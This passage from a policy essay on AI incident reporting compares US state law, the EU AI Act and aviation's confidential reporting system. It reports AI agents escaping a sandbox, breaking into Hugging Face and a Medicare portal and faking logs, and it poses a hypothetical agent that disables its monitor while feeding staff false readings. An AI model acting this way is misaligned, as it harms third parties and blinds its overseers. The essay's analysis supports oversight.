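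Three of the categories clearly do not apply. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and there was none, even though OpenAI lost control of the agents. The agents' conduct fits the catastrophe category, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, but the harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

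That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) break into its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every means of solving the task. The faked logs, which became public in late August, make this element much easier to establish.

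The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's kind of test. Arnold and Llerena argue that it probably does not, and their reading fits the law's wording better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If any evaluation qualified for the exclusion, a developer could avoid the category by calling all its internal work testing.

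Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy, because the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk and this one caused limited financial harm and no injuries. But hundreds of agents attacking a company without being asked to is surely some evidence that a much worse attack has become more likely. Suppose an expert had put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack of this kind at one in 1,000 and raised it to one in 200 after reading about the breach. The estimated risk would be five times as high but still small. The law does not specify whether that is a material increase, or whose estimate counts.

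At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The evidence about the logs was not yet public, so the state might now take a different view of the deception category. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the breach.

It would be equally uncertain whether the breach qualified in New York and Illinois, because they use the same definition, so their shorter deadline might not have applied. If the breach had qualified, and OpenAI had discovered it only on the day of its announcement, the company would have had until 5 August to report it in California and until 24 July under the 72-hour rule. Its public statement would not have satisfied either law, since both require notice to a particular agency.

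### The breach under European law

The incident may also fall outside the EU definition, for different reasons. Nobody's health suffered. Hugging Face kept running, so there was no irreversible disruption even if its service counts as critical infrastructure. Cleaning up after an intrusion costs money, but that cost is hard to describe as "serious harm to property". The best argument that the incident meets the definition concerns fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. It would depend on whether the agents reached information about people in Europe and whether that broke EU law.

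Fischer and Presta therefore think the definition arguably excludes the breach. They cite Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, for this point, although Herbosch concludes that this breach was reportable and that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. The breach would easily qualify under either document. But neither is binding law, and a court could find that they go beyond the Act's wording.

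The Act exempts the testing of models that are not yet on the market, and one of the two models was unreleased, so a company could argue that the whole episode was testing. The AI Office could answer that the other model was already on sale, or that an exercise is no longer only a test once a model breaks into someone else's computers. The second answer makes more sense as policy because the exemption exists to protect research, not intrusions into other companies' systems.

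OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the step more narrowly, as requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The request to Anthropic was about one of its models gaining access to three outside organisations. These were the first real tests of the Act's enforcement powers over such models.

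OpenAI filed a report with the EU about agents that took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report. OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. This uncertainty allows a company to report one incident formally and only answer questions about another.

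### Four events compared

Three more events show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a case from Anthropic, a model submitted visa forms to a live government site instead of a practice copy. In the second, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took a month to tell the government. The third is a hypothetical near miss that never leaves the developer's own systems. A developer asks an agent to speed up internal software. The agent finds that the monitoring program is slowing the software down, and writes a command that would switch the monitor off while sending staff false readings. An engineer sees the command waiting to run and cancels it.

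| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa forms | Medicare portal | Invented near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Arguable, as deception; California said no | No | No, unless the agent deceived its developer | Doubtful, as attempted deception |
| EU AI Act, wording of the definition | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | No |
| EU guidance and code of practice | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably not | Yes, if the breach was serious | No |
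| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably, as loss of control | Possibly, as loss of control | Probably, as loss of control | Doubtful, as attempted deception |
| US agencies' voluntary practices | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident | Control near miss |

Only the voluntary practices clearly cover all four cases. Binding law would probably not cover the near miss, though it may be the most worrying of the four for anyone concerned about models that deceive their makers. State law applies if a model "uses deceptive techniques", and a model whose command never ran has arguably not used any. The agencies wrote their definition of a near miss for such a case, but developers do not have to report near misses.

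California might also learn of the near miss through another reporting requirement. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An assessment might mention the cancelled command, but the law largely lets developers decide what their assessments contain, and a summary could easily omit a single command.

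A better definition of "incident" might still not make the visa forms reportable, because the model that submitted them was one of Anthropic's less advanced ones. If its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would apply to it, whatever it did.

The federal bill also needs to define "loss of control". On a broad reading, every agent that leaves its sandbox has escaped its developer's control, so each escape would require a report within 72 hours. On a narrow reading, a developer that can still switch the agent off has not lost control of it. The broad reading is better for learning, but it could make a fall in reports hard to interpret, because reports would fall if developers trained their models not to attempt escapes or if models became better at escaping unnoticed.

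### The case for narrow triggers

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope of SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law's purpose was not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the law as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

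One reason for a narrow rule is to limit the burden on companies, and the legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the report California requires is a few lines long, and the threshold already excludes small models. Most of the work would be deciding whether an event qualifies, which nuclear operators complained about under their own reporting rules. The deception category makes that decision harder than a simpler, wider test would.

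Companies that face fines of up to $1 million also need to know what the law requires of them, which is a good reason to prefer precise triggers. But a narrow trigger can still be imprecise. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to determine whether a model deceived anyone, and whether the event shows increased risk, before it knows whether to report. A report is supposed to help the government determine these things. A list of reportable events like the one in American aviation would give companies more certainty and could still cover more incidents.

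The best argument for a narrow rule is that an emergency agency that receives hundreds of notices about agents bypassing web filters may overlook the one about a stolen model. *Trust, but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape the law's success. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. At present, getting enough information is a far bigger problem for the state than sorting it. No escape by an AI agent had clearly met the state definition by the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta, so there was little to sort.

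Some members of Congress prefer a narrow state role. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued that regulation works better at the federal level. That is reasonable for a technology that crosses state lines, but there is no federal duty to report yet.

### The case for wider triggers

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It probably would have come closer to doing so, because the events it required developers to report included models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, even if no one was injured. But the event also had to increase the risk of a disaster, so lawyers could have had much the same argument under that bill.

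Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report stolen models and loss of control even if no harm follows. They would also include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or show a safety measure failing. All four events in the table, including the near miss, would be reportable under these criteria. They accept that such a wide duty must be easy to comply with. Most events could go into periodic reports, and in urgent cases a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. An agency would need the power to revise the list of reportable events as some kinds became familiar.

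Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards, so a law that mainly covers released products misses the period when unexpected failures are most likely. SB 53 does not exclude internal incidents, but they are unlikely to count because it requires an injury.

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The proposal would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

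The word "could" is valuable because it would cover some near misses. The rest of the wording is narrow and fits the Hugging Face breach almost perfectly. It would cover the Medicare breach only if the portal held confidential information, and the agents on the German wiki only if they accessed something confidential. It would not cover the visa forms or an agent that tries to disable its own developer's monitoring. A company tends to think first of the kind of incident it has just had, but a legislature should not base its definition on a single case. OpenAI's request is still useful evidence against the claim that developers could not handle a duty to report incidents in testing.

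In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the debate covers too few systems. They say a threshold based on computing power reveals little about how dangerous an agent is, because the danger also depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They would base the rules on those factors. A small model with access to a hospital's records can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions, and the visa forms suggest that less advanced models also break limits.

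Open models are a harder case because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer might first learn of it from the news, in which case a duty that falls only on developers would produce no early report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to all the companies that adapt, host or use a model.

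A rule for everyone who uses agents would close the largest gap in the present laws, but it could apply to millions of businesses, most of which have no safety staff and no way to tell a model's fault from their own mistake. California's rule applies to only a small number of companies. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", but he then signed a law that uses computing power as its threshold.

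A legislature could extend the duty first to companies that host models for others, because they are few and keep records, and then to businesses that let agents act on critical systems such as hospital networks or power grids. A shop whose agent sends a customer the wrong invoice would have no duty to report, but it could still use the channel that California and New York already require for reports from the public. That channel currently accepts only critical safety incidents, and a shopkeeper would be even less able than OpenAI was to recognise one.

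## Protecting people and organisations that report

The people who know most about a failure usually work for the organisation responsible for it, and they also have the most to lose by reporting it. A pilot may lose a licence, a technician may lose a job, and their employer may face fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Staff at the Berlin neuroscience department hardly used its error forms until it let them report anonymously. American aviation had found a way to overcome the same reluctance decades earlier, after a crash that killed 92 people.

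### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, strong crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to nearby Dulles. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, which they took as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only on a later part of the route, and the plane flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper, the pilots discovered their error after landing and told their company's new internal reporting programme, which warned all United pilots, but there was no system to warn pilots at other airlines. In AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, says United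 had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the wording of clearances confused its crews, but the agency "didn't know what to do with the information". If that is right, aviation lacked both a way to pass on warnings and someone whose job was to act on them.

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. In May 1975 it offered to waive disciplinary action against most people who reported incidents promptly, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Six months later it had received no reports, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces some of the distrust of the FAA to its earlier study of near collisions, in which pilots and others believed the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself.

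The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders. NASA sent 130 alerts about possible hazards and received responses to 108 of them, 70 of which led to action.

Since the FAA had also offered a waiver in 1975, changing who received the reports probably made most of the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because the FAA also won over the main aviation organisations before the relaunch, partly by agreeing to remove the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from the data. Immunity seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. Airlines' reports of near misses had collapsed a few years earlier, when an older promise of immunity expired.

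### How a report becomes an alert

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who also flies, recalls clipping a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and Accascina understood "you are cleared" when the instruction was to "remain clear". NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explain what happens to a report of such a mistake:

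1. The pilot sends the report to NASA online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that could fix the problem. NASA cannot order anyone to fix it.
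4. An analyst may telephone the pilot for more information. NASA combines reports about the same event into one record.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing, keeps no copy, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.
6. A selection of the reports goes into a public database, where an airport may appear only as "ZZZ".

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from someone else, such as the controller. It can then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events that show a pilot to be unqualified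 or incompetent.

One early case involved a danger much like the one at Dulles. On a dark night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. Eisenbraun notes that this was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) records 11,992 reports and 35 alerts in June 2026, or about one alert for every 340 reports. Some reports are copies that airlines forward from their internal programmes, so the total overstates how many people choose to write to NASA. About 42% of reports do not involve a broken rule, according to AOPA, so immunity is not the only motive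 for reporting.

### Kinds of protection

People often use "confidential" and "anonymous" as if they meant the same thing, and "immune" and "privileged" likewise. The four protections restrain different people.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it secret | A leak or a court order could reveal the name |
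| Anonymity | Nobody knows the reporter's name | Investigators may have no way to ask questions |
| Immunity | An authority gives up some or all of its power to punish | Employers may still dismiss the reporter, and victims may still sue |
| Privilege | Courts cannot force anyone to hand over the report or use it as evidence | Other records may prove the same facts |

A report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip that identifies the reporter. This order works well because analysts can ask the reporter questions before the name is removed, and the name can't leak from NASA's files afterwards. Reporters' immunity from penalties is limited and binds only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The best-known American example of legal privilege for safety reports is in health care, where a 2005 law protects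 the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations but not the patients' original medical records.

Most of these protections are based on the principle of "just culture", under which an organisation punishes recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors. An engineer who mistypes a network setting and connects a sandbox to the internet has made an honest error, while one who switches off the monitoring to finish sooner, knowing that the agents in the sandbox are attempting cyberattacks, has been reckless. Habits are harder to judge. If a whole team skips a check because its deadlines leave no time for it, changing the deadlines would do more good than punishing whoever skipped it on the day of the accident, which would teach the others to keep quiet.

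The FAA's test is easier to apply because it depends on whether the violation was inadvertent or deliberate. But it can be harsher than a just culture would be, since a pilot who knowingly flies through restricted airspace to save fuel loses the protection even if the risk was tiny.

### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose a company discovers a failure that nobody outside knows about. Let *c* be the cost of reporting it, including staff time and lost customers, and let *f* be the penalty the company faces after a report. If the company keeps quiet, outsiders find out with probability *p*, and it then pays a larger penalty *F*. A company that cares only about money will report if

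*c* + *f* < *p* × *F*

The invented figures below keep *c* at $1 million and change the other terms one at a time.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: *f* = $1 million, *p* = 10%, *F* = $10 million | $2 million | $1 million | Silence |
| Regulator waives the penalty after a report: *f* = 0 | $1 million | $1 million | Neither |
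| Discovery becomes more likely: *p* = 30% | $2 million | $3 million | Reporting |
| Penalty for silence rises: *F* = $30 million | $2 million | $3 million | Reporting |

Waiving the penalty isn't enough here, because a company that reports still loses customers. A fine for not reporting may add little pressure. New York's law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first failure to report, so if the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. Lawsuits and the loss of trust after a cover-up may matter much more than the fine.

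A regulator can lower the penalty for those who report without weakening deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a regulator can set this penalty just below what an offender would expect to pay by staying silent. In the third row of the table, staying silent costs the company $3 million on average and reporting costs it $1 million before any penalty, so the regulator could charge just under $2 million. The company would report, and the failure would still cost it almost $3 million. If the regulator waived the penalty, the failure would cost only $1 million and the company would have much less reason to prevent the next one.

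### Penalties for looking

The calculation changes if the company has not yet looked for failures. Suppose an AI developer's activity logs contain a failure it has not noticed. If the developer never checks the logs, the chance of discovery stays at 10% and the expected penalty at $1 million. If it does check, staff will know about the failure and leave records of what they found, so the chance of discovery rises to 30%. Staying silent would then carry an expected penalty of $3 million, and the developer would prefer to report for $2 million. But a developer that foresees this saves $1 million, plus the cost of the search, by never looking.

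Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analysed this problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, which concerns companies' liability for their employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring staff helps a company prevent wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence against the company. If the second effect is stronger, a harsher penalty can lead to less monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman favour additional penalties for companies that fail to monitor, investigate or report. In the example, if a developer that had not checked its logs faced a penalty of $40 million, not checking would cost it $4 million on average. Checking and reporting would then be cheaper as long as the search cost less than $2 million.

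The example leaves out a good reason to look for faults: a developer can fix them before they do more damage. Even so, the problem strengthens the case for combining a duty to report with a duty to monitor.

### Pilots and companies

A pilot who reports a confusing approach may have to fly it again next week. If *b* is the value to the reporter of having the problem fixed, the condition becomes *c* + *f* < *p* × *F* + *b*. This benefit is large for pilots, who would die in a crash, and for laboratory technicians, who may be the first to be infected.

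An AI developer has less incentive to report a failure when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Competitors also learn from the report. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who collected writing on AI incident reporting, quote a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues which says that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides while the benefits spread widely. They also cite a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. But the experts gave up nothing by agreeing, and the survey did not test what companies would do when a report could lose them customers.

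Failures are also easier to see in aviation than in AI. A reader commenting on Accascina's article points out that air traffic controllers can watch an aircraft without waiting for its pilot to report anything, whereas an AI oversight body that relies on voluntary reports can't observe failures in this way. In the formula, *p* is therefore lower for AI developers, so they risk less by not reporting.

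Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Many pilots fly into any large airport, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so removing the company's name from a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a sandbox would do little to hide its identity. ASRS gained support in 1976 partly by deleting the makes of aircraft from reports, but an AI report that omitted the model's name would be of little use to other businesses running that model.

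The aviation system therefore suits individual workers better than companies. AI engineers could have the same kind of confidential channel as laboratory staff, and their employers could be legally required to report serious events. However, the FAA can offer pilots immunity from licence suspension, whereas no regulator licenses AI engineers. Engineers have more to fear from their employers, and immunity from a regulator would not stop an employer from firing them.

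Independence matters as much for AI as it did for aviation. Accascina examines a Shared AI Findings Exchange proposed by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers", so it would have no independent operator like NASA. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that an organisation running its own programme may suppress information that embarrasses it or helps its competitors. An exchange run by several companies would reduce that risk, since no single member could suppress a report so easily. But the members would still share an interest in avoiding regulation, which is a good reason to have an outside body run it.

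### Safe harbours and liability

A safe harbour spares those who report promptly from some penalties or liability. In 1979, when the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was three years old, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, objected that such protection let people escape the consequences of their mistakes. At that time, a report to ASRS protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned that someone had filed one.

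According to Bond's figures, which Eisenbraun cites, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but immunity prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond wanted to abolish the immunity and keep only the anonymity, arguing that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that ASRS identified.

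John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of the problem itself. In about 28% of the blocked cases, it had not asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Another 40% involved shortcomings in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. By those figures, immunity itself blocked fewer than 40 cases in two years, while ASRS received more than 16,000 reports in its first three years. Immunity therefore seems worthwhile, unless some of the pilots it protected went on to cause accidents that a suspension would have prevented.

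The two sides compromised later that year. Only the person who filed a report would be protected, and that person had to prove they had filed it. The FAA would finish its investigations and could record a violation, in which case the pilot would have no immunity the next time. Supporters of the original system had feared that weaker protection would stop people from reporting, but ASRS now receives more than twice as many reports in a month as it then did in a year. Heavier air traffic and online forms must explain part of the growth, but the narrower protection clearly did not ruin the system.

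A safe harbour for AI developers or laboratories could be equally narrow. It could reduce the fine for an incident without limiting victims' right to compensation, because a regulator should waive only its own claims. Legal privilege for reports needs more care, because if a developer holds the only logs of what its agent did, a court that could see neither the report nor the logs might be unable to establish what happened. The law could protect the report and still give victims access to the logs.

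The exclusion for accidents would also need changing. A pilot almost always knows before filing a report whether the plane has crashed, but harm from a laboratory spill or a stolen AI model may appear much later. Protection should therefore depend on what the reporter knew when filing, which it does not under NIH's draft policy for laboratories.

### Whistleblowers under California's law

A whistleblower reveals an organisation's wrongdoing or dangerous conduct, usually from inside and often against its wishes. Protecting whistleblowers helps them and also changes employers' incentives, because a company is more likely to be found out if its staff are willing to speak up.

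California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing information or using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

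If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule is strong because employers can nearly always find some other reason for a dismissal.

SB 53's main weakness is that it protects only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An ordinary software engineer who catches an agent about to disable its monitor may have no protection under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers far more workers, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. The state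 does not clearly require developers to report such a near miss, so keeping it secret may be legal, and the general law may not protect the engineer either.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell a protected warning from a breach of confidence. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that the dismissals concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

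*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts of the firings. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

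OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had shared or which policies they had broken.

These statements do not settle who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, even a trusted evaluator, because details of its security could help an attacker. But for METR's investigation to be independent, METR needed to hear from OpenAI's researchers without managers deciding what those researchers could say.

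SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. As safety researchers they would probably count as covered employees, but METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so telling METR about a danger is not a protected disclosure. They would have a better case if they had raised the same danger with managers, had reasonable cause to believe that it met the law's high threshold, and could show that raising it contributed to their dismissal. A legislature could close part of this gap by protecting good-faith disclosures to an evaluator the developer has appointed, with an exception for details the evaluator does not need, such as passwords.

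The researchers also wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same. OpenAI could reduce the fear, without revealing anything confidential, by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator and naming someone independent to settle disputes about them.

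## Who is told, how soon and how much

Even a willing and well-protected reporter can tell the wrong people or report too late. After an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer or a virus escapes from a laboratory, the affected party, the government, other developers or laboratories, and the public may need to hear about it, but they need different facts at different times.

### The affected party and the Medicare breach

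The affected party should usually be told first, because it may be the only one that can fix the vulnerability or treat the patient. It needs to know what was affected, when and by what route, and whom to call with questions. An explanation of why the event happened can come later.

OpenAI did this badly in Australia. In June 2026 the company was training an experimental model, meant only for internal use, to answer research questions from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figure and found a way to run commands on the server of the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It retrieved internal files,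 statistics and credentials such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released after a senator asked for them. The last two dates in the table are American and the others are Australian.

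| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI recorded the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 0 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency find the email | 30 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 34 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 38 |
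| 23 September | The prime minister announces the breach at the United Nations | 42 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 47 |

OpenAI was responsible for 29 of the 38 days the news took to reach the prime minister's office, and the government for the other nine. The company wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day, although the agency also has a security centre that works around the clock. They then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. Checking first is sensible when a stranger reports a possible weakness, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used this one.

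OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its internal investigation. Fischer and Presta report that it has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The extra weeks did not make the notice accurate. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in its later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have meant different kinds of credential, but Services Australia still needed to know which passwords or keys to replace.

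OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. At a health agency in Victoria, its agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI could not determine whether the agency had meant outsiders to have those statistics. Only the agency could answer that, so OpenAI needed to tell it about the activity to find out.

Some early notices will be wrong, which is a reason to check that an event happened before reporting it. OpenAI had made this check by 12 August. The risk of error doesn't justify waiting for a full explanation while other intruders could use the same route.

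OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's response to it. At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notice of breaches and regular updates, and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans for 2027. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised the delay, but said after the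 apology that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day, the company told the Philadelphia police about the false tip that its model had submitted in July. A promise like Orr's covers only the time after a company discovers an event, and discovery can take longer than notification. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the Medicare breach, and the company did not record the breach until 54 days had passed.

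### First notice, update and final report

In staged reporting, the reporter first sends a short notice with what the recipient needs at once, then sends updates as more facts are established, and finally a report that explains the cause. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses staged reporting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, summarises the code's schedule, and the table applies that schedule to the Medicare breach.

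| Stage | Timing under the code | What OpenAI could have sent |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | By 17 August: the date, the server, the route in, a telephone number, and a warning that the review was unfinished |
| Updates | Every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident | By 14 September: the files and credentials retrieved, and the result of the search for medical records |
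| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | Why the agent exceeded its task, which controls failed, and what the company had changed |

The dates are based on the code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The code governs reports to the EU's AI Office, so OpenAI had no duty to follow it in Australia. But the company was late by the code's standard. Its only message before mid-September arrived four days before a second one would have been due.

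Reporting in stages resolves the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines, because the first notice doesn't have to mention a cause. It also makes errors easier to correct. If OpenAI had told Services Australia in August that it had found no sign of stolen credentials "so far", the agency could have replaced the credentials as a precaution and expected a firmer answer within weeks.

Reporting in stages creates its own problems. A company may send the first notice and lose interest in the rest, so the recipient should keep the case open until the final report arrives. Four weeks between updates may suit a regulator but is too slow for an agency with an intruder's files on its server. The reporter should tell the affected party about each important finding as soon as it is made, especially if it contradicts an earlier message.

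Few companies had published plans for reporting failures before the incidents of 2026. In a survey whose latest sources date from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some may have had internal plans. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but the Medicare notice still went to a public inbox.

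### When an outside tester runs the model

Everyone agreed that OpenAI should have reported the Medicare breach, because it had built and was running the agent. Responsibility was less clear in May 2026, when Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during tests that an outside security firm, Irregular, was running.

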